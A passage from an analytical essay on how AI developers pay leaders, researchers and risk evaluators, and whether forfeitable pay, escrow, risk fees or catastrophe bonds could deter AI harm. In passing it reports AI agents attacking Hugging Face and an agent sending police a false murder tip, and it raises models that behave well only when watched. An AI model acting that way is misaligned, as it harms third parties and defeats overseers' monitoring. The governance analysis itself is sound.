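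| Credit Suisse, unpaid bonuses | Deferred pay | State support for the bank | The finance ministry | CHF 50–60m, plus part of 2023's bonuses |
| Credit Suisse, after Archegos | Pay of a dismissed executive | A large trading loss | The bank | $8.7m, later returned |
| Wells Fargo | Shares, options and some past pay | Sales misconduct | The independent directors | More than $180m |
| Transocean | Annual safety bonus | Injury and severity rates | A formula, approved by the board | Part of the bonus; they gave the rest away |
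| TEPCO | All the directors' wealth | Failure to act on a warning | A court | 13.3 trillion yen ordered, then reversed |

Only a falling share price cost executives money without anyone having to make a decision, and no executive could sue over it. But the share price reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

Although the contingent awards at Credit Suisse also looked automatic, somebody had to decide whether a Viability Event had occurred, and arbitrators still disagreed about it three and a half years later. A purely numerical trigger would have been clearer, but it would probably have failed because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the end. Awards that lapsed only below a minimum capital ratio would have survived a rescue that put public money at risk. Transocean's formula had a similar defect, since it measured injuries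 precisely but gave the deaths so little weight that the year still rated as good.

Directors can respond to harm that no formula anticipated, as they did at Wells Fargo. But they may wait until the public is angry, and an employee may persuade a court or arbitrator that the directors went too far. Clear warnings in the pay contract seem to help. The Swiss Supreme Court relied partly on such warnings when it upheld the government's cut.

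Triggers that don't depend on fault are quicker to apply, but they also penalize people who had little to do with the failure. One manager who lost contingent awards at Credit Suisse had left in December 2019, more than three years before the rescue. He couldn't escape the loss by leaving, which is what a designer of such awards would want, but he also couldn't prevent the bank's later mistakes. TEPCO's directors, at the other extreme, could lose money only if a court found that they personally should have acted.

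A firm could combine the two approaches by freezing deferred pay automatically after certain events, such as a death or a state rescue, and letting an outside panel decide how much to release. Managers would then have to justify being paid, so directors would not have to argue for cutting their colleagues' pay. At Transocean, this rule would have frozen the safety bonus on the day of the explosion, regardless of the year's injury rate.

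## How AI developers pay their leaders, researchers and safety staff

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems pay their leaders and staff largely in shares. Very little of the pay they have disclosed would be at risk after an accident that didn't lower the share price. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has disclosed the most detail, because it had to publish its leaders' pay before it could sell shares to the public.

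Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November with newer accounts. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, such as those promised to employees.

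### Anthropic's leaders

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received pay worth $17.96m, according to Financial Express. This included a salary of $654,167, restricted stock units worth $9.26m and options worth $4.03m. Most of the rest paid for his personal security. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received $16.41m on similar terms, and each now has a salary of $1.38m. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic wants its share awards to keep its leaders in their jobs and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

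These sums are tiny next to the shares that the founders already own. Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280m and still has roughly 239 million shares and restricted stock units, some of them in trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. At the offer price they are worth nearly $20bn. A fall of ten cents in the share price therefore costs him more than his whole pay package for 2025. (The headline of Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, is misleading, because the founders sold at the offer price in the offering itself. Dario Amodei sold only 1.4 per cent of his holding.)

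The newer awards are a form of long vesting. Each of the Amodeis received 1.7 million restricted stock units in June 2025. One twelfth would vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly, provided that they stayed with the company and its registration for the listing took effect. The listing condition gave them mixed incentives. A safety scandal that delayed the listing would have delayed their awards, but so would a long halt to fix a safety problem, if it deterred investors. Now that Anthropic has listed, the awards depend only on continued employment and the share price.

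The Amodeis' options now behave much like shares. They can buy shares at $2.38 under the options from June 2025 and at $17.66 under those from February 2026. With the shares near $83, each option gains or loses almost a dollar for each dollar the share price moves. The Amodeis would again be tempted to gamble, as option holders usually are, only if the share price fell most of the way to $17.66.

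Each of the Amodeis receives two years' salary and an extra 12 months of vesting if Anthropic dismisses them without cause or they resign for what the contract counts as a good reason. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, receives one year's salary and the same extra vesting. If he loses his job around the time of a takeover, all his unvested awards can vest immediately. Anthropic valued that protection at $134m at the end of 2025, when it put the share price at $17.66.

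Early vesting partly defeats the purpose of long vesting, because an executive who loses the job after something goes wrong can keep awards that would otherwise lapse. It therefore matters a lot whether a serious safety failure would count as cause for dismissal. The two years' salary is the closest thing to inside debt in the package, but it comes to about $2.8m, or $1 for every $7,000 that Dario Amodei holds in shares.

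Anthropic can claw back executives' pay after it corrects its accounts, which is also the trigger in the SEC's rule, so an AI accident alone wouldn't be enough. Its ban on hedging, which Bebchuk also recommended, is more useful than the clawback. Executives also can't pledge their shares as security for loans.

### When founders and staff can sell

A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for some time after a listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic's founders can sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the company reports its first-quarter results for 2027 or after 180 days, whichever comes first. They can sell the rest after the third-quarter results or from 18 November 2027, whichever comes first.

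A lock-up is meant to protect new investors from too many shares being sold at once, and this one is short compared with schemes meant to make leaders bear the consequences of their decisions. Bebchuk would have spread the release over five years. Anthropic's founders could sell all their shares within a year of the listing, possibly before anyone knew whether a model trained in 2027 had done serious harm.

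Other employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait at least 60 days between making a plan and selling. Most companies require such plans only from senior staff. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also keeps an employee who discovers a dangerous flaw from quickly selling before other people hear about it.

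### The founders' pledge and the trustees' fees

All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. The pledges are worth $112bn at the offer price, but *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they aren't legally binding.

Under the pledge, the founders would keep only a fifth of any gain in their shares and bear only a fifth of any loss, so the share price could still tempt them to take risks. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of adding $5bn to a founder's shares or taking $3bn away. With the pledge, the founder personally stands to gain $1bn or lose $0.6bn, so the gamble still pays. A founder who cares as much about the charities' money as about private wealth would still weigh the full $5bn and $3bn. The pledge can make a founder more careful only by making money matter less than other things, such as a good reputation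 or other people's safety.

The founders can also keep control of Anthropic with a much smaller stake than they have now. A separate company that they own together has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder can remain a member of that company by keeping 2 per cent of the shares they held at the listing. Dario Amodei's 2 per cent would be worth about $400m.

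A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees". Each receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair another $25,000, according to Financial Express. Their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or on what the company does, and they can't own its shares.

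Anthropic has already accepted that some of the people who oversee it should have no financial stake in its success. It hasn't applied this principle to its outside directors, who will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They have the most to lose from a fall in the share price, which wouldn't affect the trustees financially.

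### Other developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and discloses less. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5m per employee that year. The company was also ending a rule that made new staff work six months before any of their equity vested. At $1.5m a year, someone who left after three months under the old rule would have given up about $375,000. Without the wait, a worried newcomer loses less money by leaving, but the company also has less unvested pay that it could cancel after a safety failure.

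The chiefs of larger technology companies often receive modest yearly pay compared with the shares they already hold. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, received $10.9m in 2025, most of it for security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. His pay was $213.9m by a second measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes a salary of $1 and depends on his shares.

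Elon Musk received $54,080 in 2025 as head of SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. SpaceX has promised him restricted shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. The award shows that a board can attach unusual conditions to shares, but neither of these refers to harm.

Microsoft has gone furthest towards tying leaders' pay to a kind of harm. In 2024, after serious breaches of its systems, it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2m, about half what he would otherwise have got. Unlike inside debt, this penalty can apply when customers are harmed but the company stays solvent. But Nadella's total pay rose to $79m, and a yearly bonus can't reflect a breach discovered after it is paid.

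| Element of pay | Nearest of the four designs | What makes the holder lose | Whose losses the holder shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that founders and staff already own | Long vesting, once the wait is over | A fall in the share price | Shareholders' |
| Restricted stock units | Long vesting | Leaving early, or a fall in the share price | Shareholders' |
| Anthropic's 2026 options | Long vesting | A fall in the share price, down to $17.66 | Shareholders', down to that price |
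| Severance pay | Inside debt | Anthropic can't pay its debts | Creditors', to a trivial extent |
| Anthropic's clawback | Clawback of a bonus | A correction to the accounts | Those of investors misled by the accounts |
| Microsoft's security bonus | A bonus, but not a deferred one | Poor progress on security | Customers', as far as the goals reflect them |
| Trustees' fees | None | Nothing connected with results | Nobody's |

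None of these elements is a personal bond, and the shares expose their holders to only part of any harm done to outsiders. If a court made Anthropic pay $100bn in damages, its value of $1.1 trillion might fall by about 9 per cent, which would cost Dario Amodei around $1.8bn. If the harm exceeded $1.1 trillion, his shares would already be worthless, so the excess would cost him nothing more.

### Why employees might resist a pause

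Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold equity worth $232bn (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44m each, although early employees must have far more than recent ones. As a rough check, the lock-up terms allowed up to 316 million shares to be sold on the first day. If those were a tenth of the shares held by staff and former staff, their total holdings would be worth about $262bn at the offer price.

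Suppose Anthropic considers pausing work on its next model for safety reasons, and that its share price would fall by a fifth if it did. The average employee would lose $8.8m on paper. Suppose also that the pause would remove all risk of a disaster, which would make the shares worthless. An employee who cared only about the shares would support the pause only if the chance of disaster was above 20 per cent. If the chance was 5 per cent, which most people would find alarming, the employee would be better off financially if work continued.

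Many employees joined Anthropic because they took the dangers of AI seriously, but their wish to do good can also give them a reason to want a high share price. About half of the staff take part in a programme through which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity. For longer-serving employees, it adds three shares for each one pledged. One who pledges $10m of shares therefore directs $40m to charity, and those charities would lose $8m if the share price fell by a fifth.

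Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund for public causes. The board can add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. A pause that lowered the share price would therefore also reduce what the fund could give away.

Employees can act on these interests by voting on certain matters and by threatening to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. OpenAI had been preparing a sale that would have let staff turn shares into cash. The letter doesn't prove that staff acted to protect their equity, because loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board could explain it just as well. But it does show how hard it is for a board to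 go against nearly all its staff.

Equity probably creates less resistance to an industry-wide pause than to a pause by one company, because a company that stops alone also loses ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. He added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." To keep that promise, he may have to disappoint employees as well as investors.

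The simplest way to weaken the conflict is to let staff sell some of their equity. An employee with $44m who sells the 45 per cent allowed in the first two windows has about $24m left, so the pause would cost them $4.8m instead of $8.8m. A company could also pay more of each new award in cash or in a fund that holds many companies' shares, although an industry-wide pause might still hurt a fund heavily invested in technology.

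Another remedy is to promise to compensate staff for losses from a pause. If Anthropic covered half of the loss in the example, this would cost its other shareholders about $23bn. The promise would have to be limited to pauses ordered by someone independent, such as a regulator or the trust, because staff could otherwise profit by calling any commercial delay a safety pause. Selling shares seems a better first step, since it costs the company little and doesn't require anyone to define a pause. It also reduces what staff would lose in an accident, but at these odds owning shares discourages a pause much more than it encourages care.

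### Should risk evaluators own shares?

The conflict of interest is greatest for the employees whose job is to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, argued that AI companies pay these people largely in shares, which would probably fall in value if the companies stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe therefore risks losing a lot of money. Paying evaluators in cash would remove this conflict.

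Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose from it. If an evaluator with $44m of shares says a model is too dangerous to release, nobody can accuse them of saying so for money.

Whether this favours equity depends on how often the evaluator keeps quiet. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also about 20 per cent of the safe ones, since a false alarm costs nothing. An evaluator with shares is slower to warn in both cases. (All these rates are invented.)

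| | Paid in cash | Holds shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a dangerous model | 90% | 50% |
| Warns about a safe model | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 33% | 74% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after no warning | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Greenblatt is right about warnings in this example, because those from the evaluator with shares are much more reliable. But that evaluator's approvals are much less reliable, and a company acts on an approval every time it releases a model. Over 1,000 models, the evaluator with shares would miss 40 more dangerous ones and raise 162 fewer false alarms than the evaluator paid in cash. Cash is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about four times as bad as delaying a safe one, which seems very likely for the most capable systems.

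A warning's credibility also matters less when other people can check the evidence. If the evaluator can show colleagues a model helping to make a weapon, it hardly matters who owns shares. Greenblatt's point is stronger for judgements that are hard to demonstrate, such as a suspicion that a model behaves well only because it detects it is being watched.

Anthropic could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Paying 100 evaluators $1.5m a year each, about the average value of OpenAI's stock pay, would cost $150m, and Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Shares that evaluators already own would be harder to deal with. A new cash salary would do little to change the incentives of someone who still holds $44m in shares, so the company would also have to ask evaluators to sell, as the trustees' rules in effect do.

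### Forfeiture as a threat and as a sacrifice

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms after public criticism. But the threat may still have kept some former employees silent, and there would be no record of what they might have said.

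This precedent complicates proposals to let AI companies cancel pay after a disaster. A clause that lets a company take back shares from anyone who harms its interests could be used to punish the person who caused a safety failure or the person who told the public about it. Such a clause would at least have to list the harms that trigger it, protect people who report dangers, and leave the decision to someone outside the company.

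Jacob Coxon forfeited equity at Anthropic in the more ordinary way, by leaving before it vested. According to NDTV, he resigned in September 2026, shortly before the vesting date, and warned that AI could kill all humans. This is the sort of warning Greenblatt had in mind. Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though it can't show that he was right.

His case also shows how vesting can discourage people with the same fears from leaving or speaking out. A colleague with a mortgage might have waited for the vesting date, or never left, and nobody outside the company would know. One person giving up equity to speak is therefore little evidence of how many others kept theirs and stayed quiet.

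### Different stakes for leaders and evaluators

Leaders and evaluators need different financial stakes. A leader decides how much risk to take, so it makes sense for the leader to lose something when the risk harms other people. An evaluator estimates how large the risk is, and any payment that depends on the estimate is likely to distort it. Evaluators who own shares have a reason to call a model safe, and fining them for every missed danger would encourage them to call everything dangerous.

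Fixed cash pay for evaluators, like that of Anthropic's trustees, avoids both problems. It isn't enough to make them independent, because a company can still promote the evaluators it finds convenient and dismiss the others. Long contracts would help, and so would using outside evaluators, whom a regulator or a fund financed by the whole industry could pay. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep its promise to let outside evaluators into the company.

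Researchers who build the models create risks and also notice them. They could reasonably keep some shares, as long as they can sell them regularly and don't lose unvested awards for reporting a danger in good faith.

No ordinary bonus is large enough to matter to a founder. The bonus Nadella gave up at Microsoft was worth less than Dario Amodei loses when Anthropic's shares fall by three cents. A founder's safety stake would therefore have to include shares he already owns. Anthropic could ask its founders to lock up a large part of their holdings for many years and let an outside panel cancel some of those shares after a serious accident. The founders would have to agree, since they own the shares and control most of the votes.

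## Whether deferred losses could deter diffuse, delayed or total harm from AI

A founder who locked up a large part of his shares would need to know what could make him forfeit them. The threat of forfeiture has a very different chance of working for different kinds of harm. An AI system might break into another company, and investigators might trace the attack within months. It might contribute to harm that appears only years later, or that several developers cause together. In the worst case it might kill everyone, leaving nobody to take the shares.

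### An attack that investigators could trace

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI had been testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his claims that hundreds of agents took part over more than two days and that the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI developer had found the same problem.

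Inside debt and accounting clawbacks would have cost OpenAI's leaders nothing, because the company could still pay its debts and the attack did not make its accounts inaccurate.

Malus could have worked much better. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack, the victim is easy to identify, and even a three-year deferral would have left plenty of time to investigate. But the trigger would have had to cover more than released products, because according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

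Basing penalties on the number of incidents would also work badly. If each incident cost a leader 5 per cent of their deferred pay, the first 20 would use it all up, leaving no penalty for the other 60. An outside panel could instead judge how serious each incident was and whether the company had fixed the weakness behind the previous one.

The panel could also consider near misses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed making developers liable for events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The proposal concerns companies' liability, but the same test would suit deferred pay because it would let a panel cut a bonus after a break-in that only by luck did little damage.

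The threshold for cutting pay should be much lower than the threshold for stopping a model. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) describes a draft law that would let a court block a model only if it threatened $1bn of damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Few incidents would qualify, so a pay rule with the same threshold would rarely apply.

### Would companies hide their incidents?

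Suppose a leader has $30m of deferred pay, and the panel takes $6m for an incident that the company reports promptly and the whole $30m for one that it hides. The leader loses less on average by hiding an incident only if the chance that someone else will discover it is below 20 per cent. If the panel takes $15m for a reported incident, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. A panel can therefore punish carelessness severely without encouraging concealment only if hidden incidents are likely to be discovered. With an 80 per cent chance of discovery, it could take up to $24m for a reported incident without making concealment worthwhile.

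A company may also not know what its agents have done. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the governments involved months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose any incidents they knew about. A penalty for known incidents gives leaders a reason not to search the logs, so the panel would itself need access to them.

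Employees are another source of information, but a pay penalty could make managers more anxious to control what they say. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but the three warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit with a similar complaint against xAI.

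The best solution is probably to make no cuts for a near miss that the company reports quickly and then fixes, and to keep the large cuts for late reports and repeated failures. Staff who talk to the panel would need protection from dismissal.

American nuclear operators set a useful precedent after the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Trout describes a case in which a company's managers ignored warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute had no formula for cutting pay, but it had inspectors inside the plants and could bypass the managers.

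Anthropic's draft law would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls that a conflict of interest. The conflict would be worse if the evaluators' findings also determined how much the developer's leaders earned, so it would be safer to pay evaluators from a fund financed by all the developers.

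### Harm that comes late or has many causes

Suppose that releasing a model early adds $1bn to a leader's stake and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that investigators would trace the catastrophe to the leader half the time. Under the deterrence condition for a personal bond, the leader must stand to lose at least $1bn ÷ (0.01 × 0.5), or $200bn. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that rises to $322bn if the loss comes after five years and about $1.35 trillion if it comes after twenty. Dario Amodei's Anthropic shares are worth nearly $20bn, about a tenth of the $200bn needed if the loss is immediate.

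Long escrow, in which a third party holds the assets until the danger has passed, can offset the leader's discounting of later losses. If the assets grow at 10 per cent a year and the leader would forfeit the growth too, a longer wait doesn't weaken the threat. But the escrow shouldn't hold the company's own shares. If a catastrophe cut the value of $20bn of shares by 90 per cent, forfeiting them would cost the leader only another $2bn.

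Reducing the leader's gain, unlike escrow, can bring the necessary forfeit down from $200bn to an amount the leader owns. Suppose the $1bn gain comes from a 5 per cent rise in $20bn of shares. If the leader exchanges nine tenths of the shares for a broad fund held in escrow, the gain falls to $100m and the necessary forfeit to $20bn, which is everything the leader has. This is still drastic, but it is possible. Anthropic's founders could make the exchange and keep control, which requires only 2 per cent of their original holdings.

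Attribution is harder. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert has proposed tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* explains. They are the goal that developers set for a system, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. This could help a panel to divide blame for one system's conduct. (The panel would have to ignore the small print. Dickinson Wright notes that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.)

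The five layers help less when any of several similar systems might have caused the harm, for example if criminals used models from four developers to plan an attack. Some harm may also involve no wrongful act. One participant in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagined AI systems gradually taking every job and outbidding people for resources. A panel would not be able to trace that outcome to a single decision.

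Leaders across the industry could pool their escrowed wealth and all lose some of it after a catastrophe the industry caused, which would avoid the need to identify a single culprit. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* makes a similar proposal for companies. If one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others would cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Friedman modelled this on American schemes in which insurers cover a failed competitor's obligations.

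Friedman's rule wouldn't do much to deter the company that caused the disaster, which would already be bankrupt. The rule relies on that company's rivals to restrain it beforehand. Friedman expected rivals to monitor one another and share safety techniques. That seems plausible for a handful of companies that know each other well, although a careful leader could still lose a fortune because of a reckless rival he couldn't stop.

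The table shows the forfeit needed to deter the same $1bn gain under different triggers. The probabilities are invented.

| Trigger | Added chance of the event | Chance of tracing it | Forfeit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with one possible culprit | 1% | 50% | $200bn |
| Catastrophe with several possible culprits | 1% | 20% | $500bn |
| Catastrophe from the industry, with pooled forfeits | 1% | 90% | $111bn |
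| Serious near miss | 25% | 80% | $5bn |

Only the penalty for near misses is a sum that some founders could pay. It works because near misses are more common than catastrophes and happen sooner, so the panel can act while the leader is still in the job. But it assumes that dangerous releases give some warning. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no near misses, and its developer's leaders would lose no money until the damage was done.

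Staff turnover is a further problem, because a researcher who leaves after three years has no control over what the company does in the tenth. It would be fairer to tie each year's deferred pay to the models the person worked on that year. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. People who resign because they think a model is dangerous shouldn't lose money if it proves to be. But if a formal objection were enough to protect someone's pay, staff would have reason to file one before every release. The panel would have to check whether the person had tried to change the decision.

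### When nobody is left to collect

If a catastrophe kills everyone, the chance of collecting a forfeit is zero, so no sum is large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition. The leader would also die, and someone willing to risk their own life and the lives of everyone they know won't stop for fear of losing deferred pay as well.

A rational leader who sees the danger clearly might still take the risk in the hope of a very large benefit. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant asked whether people would accept a 16 per cent chance of dying within ten years in exchange for a better chance of living for more than a thousand years.

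One response is to punish smaller harms more heavily. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a modest harm that suggests it was also risking an uninsurable one. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubted that this would work, because such warning signs may be hard to find, juries' estimates would vary widely, and companies might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety.

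Trout would instead charge developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model above a certain amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the fee would depend on the estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $20bn. A developer that halved the risk would save $10bn, whether or not the catastrophe ever happened. (These numbers are invented. The American government used to charge nuclear operators for its own guarantee according to each plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant carefully.)

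The estimates would come from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would pay respondents extra for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if people predicted on average that 15 per cent of respondents would call a risk serious, and 30 per cent did, that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest. A developer's own answers would not count towards its fee. Developers could agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, because that would raise its rivals' fees. Trout admitted that the method needs more testing.

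The idea of "apocalypse insurance" goes further. Companies would compensate people now for putting their lives at risk, because nobody would be left to compensate after an apocalypse. One participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated a rough price by taking a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100, valuing the world at twenty times its yearly output, and spreading the cost over 77 years. This came to about $100bn a year for the whole industry. Friedman cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 per cent, which would raise the price to about $1.3 trillion a year.

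Other participants raised stronger objections than the uncertainty of the price. Some people wouldn't accept any payment for a serious risk of death, so companies could never compensate everyone, though this matters less if the fee is meant only to make developers careful. An official with the power to charge for harm that hasn't happened could abuse that power. And a company might offer to pay by promising humanity a slightly larger share of an imaginary future fortune, which would cost it nothing today.

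A pay holdback could follow estimated risk in the same way. If an early release raises the estimated chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the leader would have to lose $1bn at once to cancel the gain from releasing early. The sum is $1bn instead of $200bn because the leader pays whether or not the catastrophe happens, and nobody has to trace the harm to its cause. If the experts notice only half of the increase, the panel has to charge $2bn per percentage point to take the same $1bn.

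The panel would have to cancel shares rather than just delay their release. Suppose a founder has $20bn in escrow and expects to receive a fifth of it each year. Delaying one year's $4bn by a year would cost him at most about $360m at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and less if the shares rose in the meantime.

Shareholders could easily undo a charge that fell only on the leader. A release that adds 5 per cent to Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value adds $1bn to Amodei's stake and about $54bn to everyone else's, so the other shareholders would gladly repay him the $1bn. A $55bn fee on the company would remove the gain for all of them, including the $1bn on the shares Amodei already owns. If a government can charge the company accurately in advance, ordinary shares pass the cost on to the leader, and a special pay design adds little.

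Both kinds of charge depend on the estimates. A leader with billions of dollars at stake in a survey of experts has good reason to make the company safer, but also to win the experts' favor and withhold bad results from them.

### Pay tied to the price of catastrophe bonds

A market price might be harder to influence than a panel. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggested creating one by having AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return, called the coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money.

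The coupon equals the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss, which rewards investors for the uncertainty. Reti and Weil guessed an expected loss of 2 per cent and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. They would also vary each developer's coupon with an independent rating of its safety practices.

They didn't propose linking the bonds to pay, but a company could cut its leaders' bonuses when its coupon rose. This would resemble the link to default insurance that Bolton and colleagues designed for banks, but the price would reflect harm to outsiders. It would also move long before any disaster.

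However, the price would be a noisy measure of the danger. With an expected loss of 2 per cent and a multiple of 5, the coupon is 12 per cent. If the expected loss rises to 3 per cent while investors come to accept a multiple of 3, the coupon is still 12 per cent, so the leader's bonus doesn't change even though the danger has grown by half.

The market would also be small. Reti and Weil estimated that five developers paying $10m a year each could support $350m to $500m of cover at first, perhaps growing to $3bn to $5bn within years. A founder worth $20bn could buy enough of the bonds to hold their price up. Investors would care only about losses up to the size of the fund, so they would treat a $1bn disaster and a $10 trillion one the same.

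The bonds' price is no guide to the risk of total harm, because investors who expect to die with everyone else have no reason to demand a higher coupon. Reti and Weil argued that the bonds would still make extinction less likely, since they reward safety practices that help against every kind of disaster. Some practices do help this broadly, such as strict control over what AI agents can access, but the bonds may not reward precautions that matter only for systems far more capable than today's.

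Reti and Weil also suggested a trigger much like an automatic freeze on deferred pay. A measurable technical failure would immediately move money into escrow, and a court would decide later whether to pay it out.

### Rivals, rich founders and sincere beliefs

Even a well-designed forfeit may fail because of what its holder believes about rivals. If another company would release a similar model three months later anyway, an early release might add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 1. The necessary forfeit would then rise from $200bn to $1 trillion. No forfeit will deter a leader who believes that releasing early lowers the chance of catastrophe by keeping his company ahead of worse ones.

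A leader can hold this belief and still take the danger very seriously. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, yet Anthropic keeps building more powerful models. Telling him the risk is real won't change his mind, because he already thinks it is. A forfeit that every developer adopted would work better, since each leader could then expect the others to slow down too.

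Other leaders may sincerely think the risk is tiny. Trout argued that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate it, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. This favours charging leaders in advance over making them forfeit money later, because a leader who thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore a penalty that depends on one but will still have to pay an annual fee.

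A company that deferred pay on its own would find it harder to hire. A researcher offered $1.5m a year in ordinary shares by one company and the same sum locked up for ten years by another will take the ordinary shares, unless the second company pays more. A rule that applied to all AI companies would remove that choice, at least in the countries that adopted it.

Founders are harder to deter with financial losses because they have so much money. A founder who loses $19bn of $20bn still has a billion dollars and can live as before. He may care much more about running the company, so the panel could instead take away his votes or his job after a serious failure. Managers at the nuclear company that ignored its inspectors lost their jobs in a similar way. But Anthropic's founders have enough votes to block a rule that could remove them. Investors had the most leverage before the listing, when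 the company still wanted their money.

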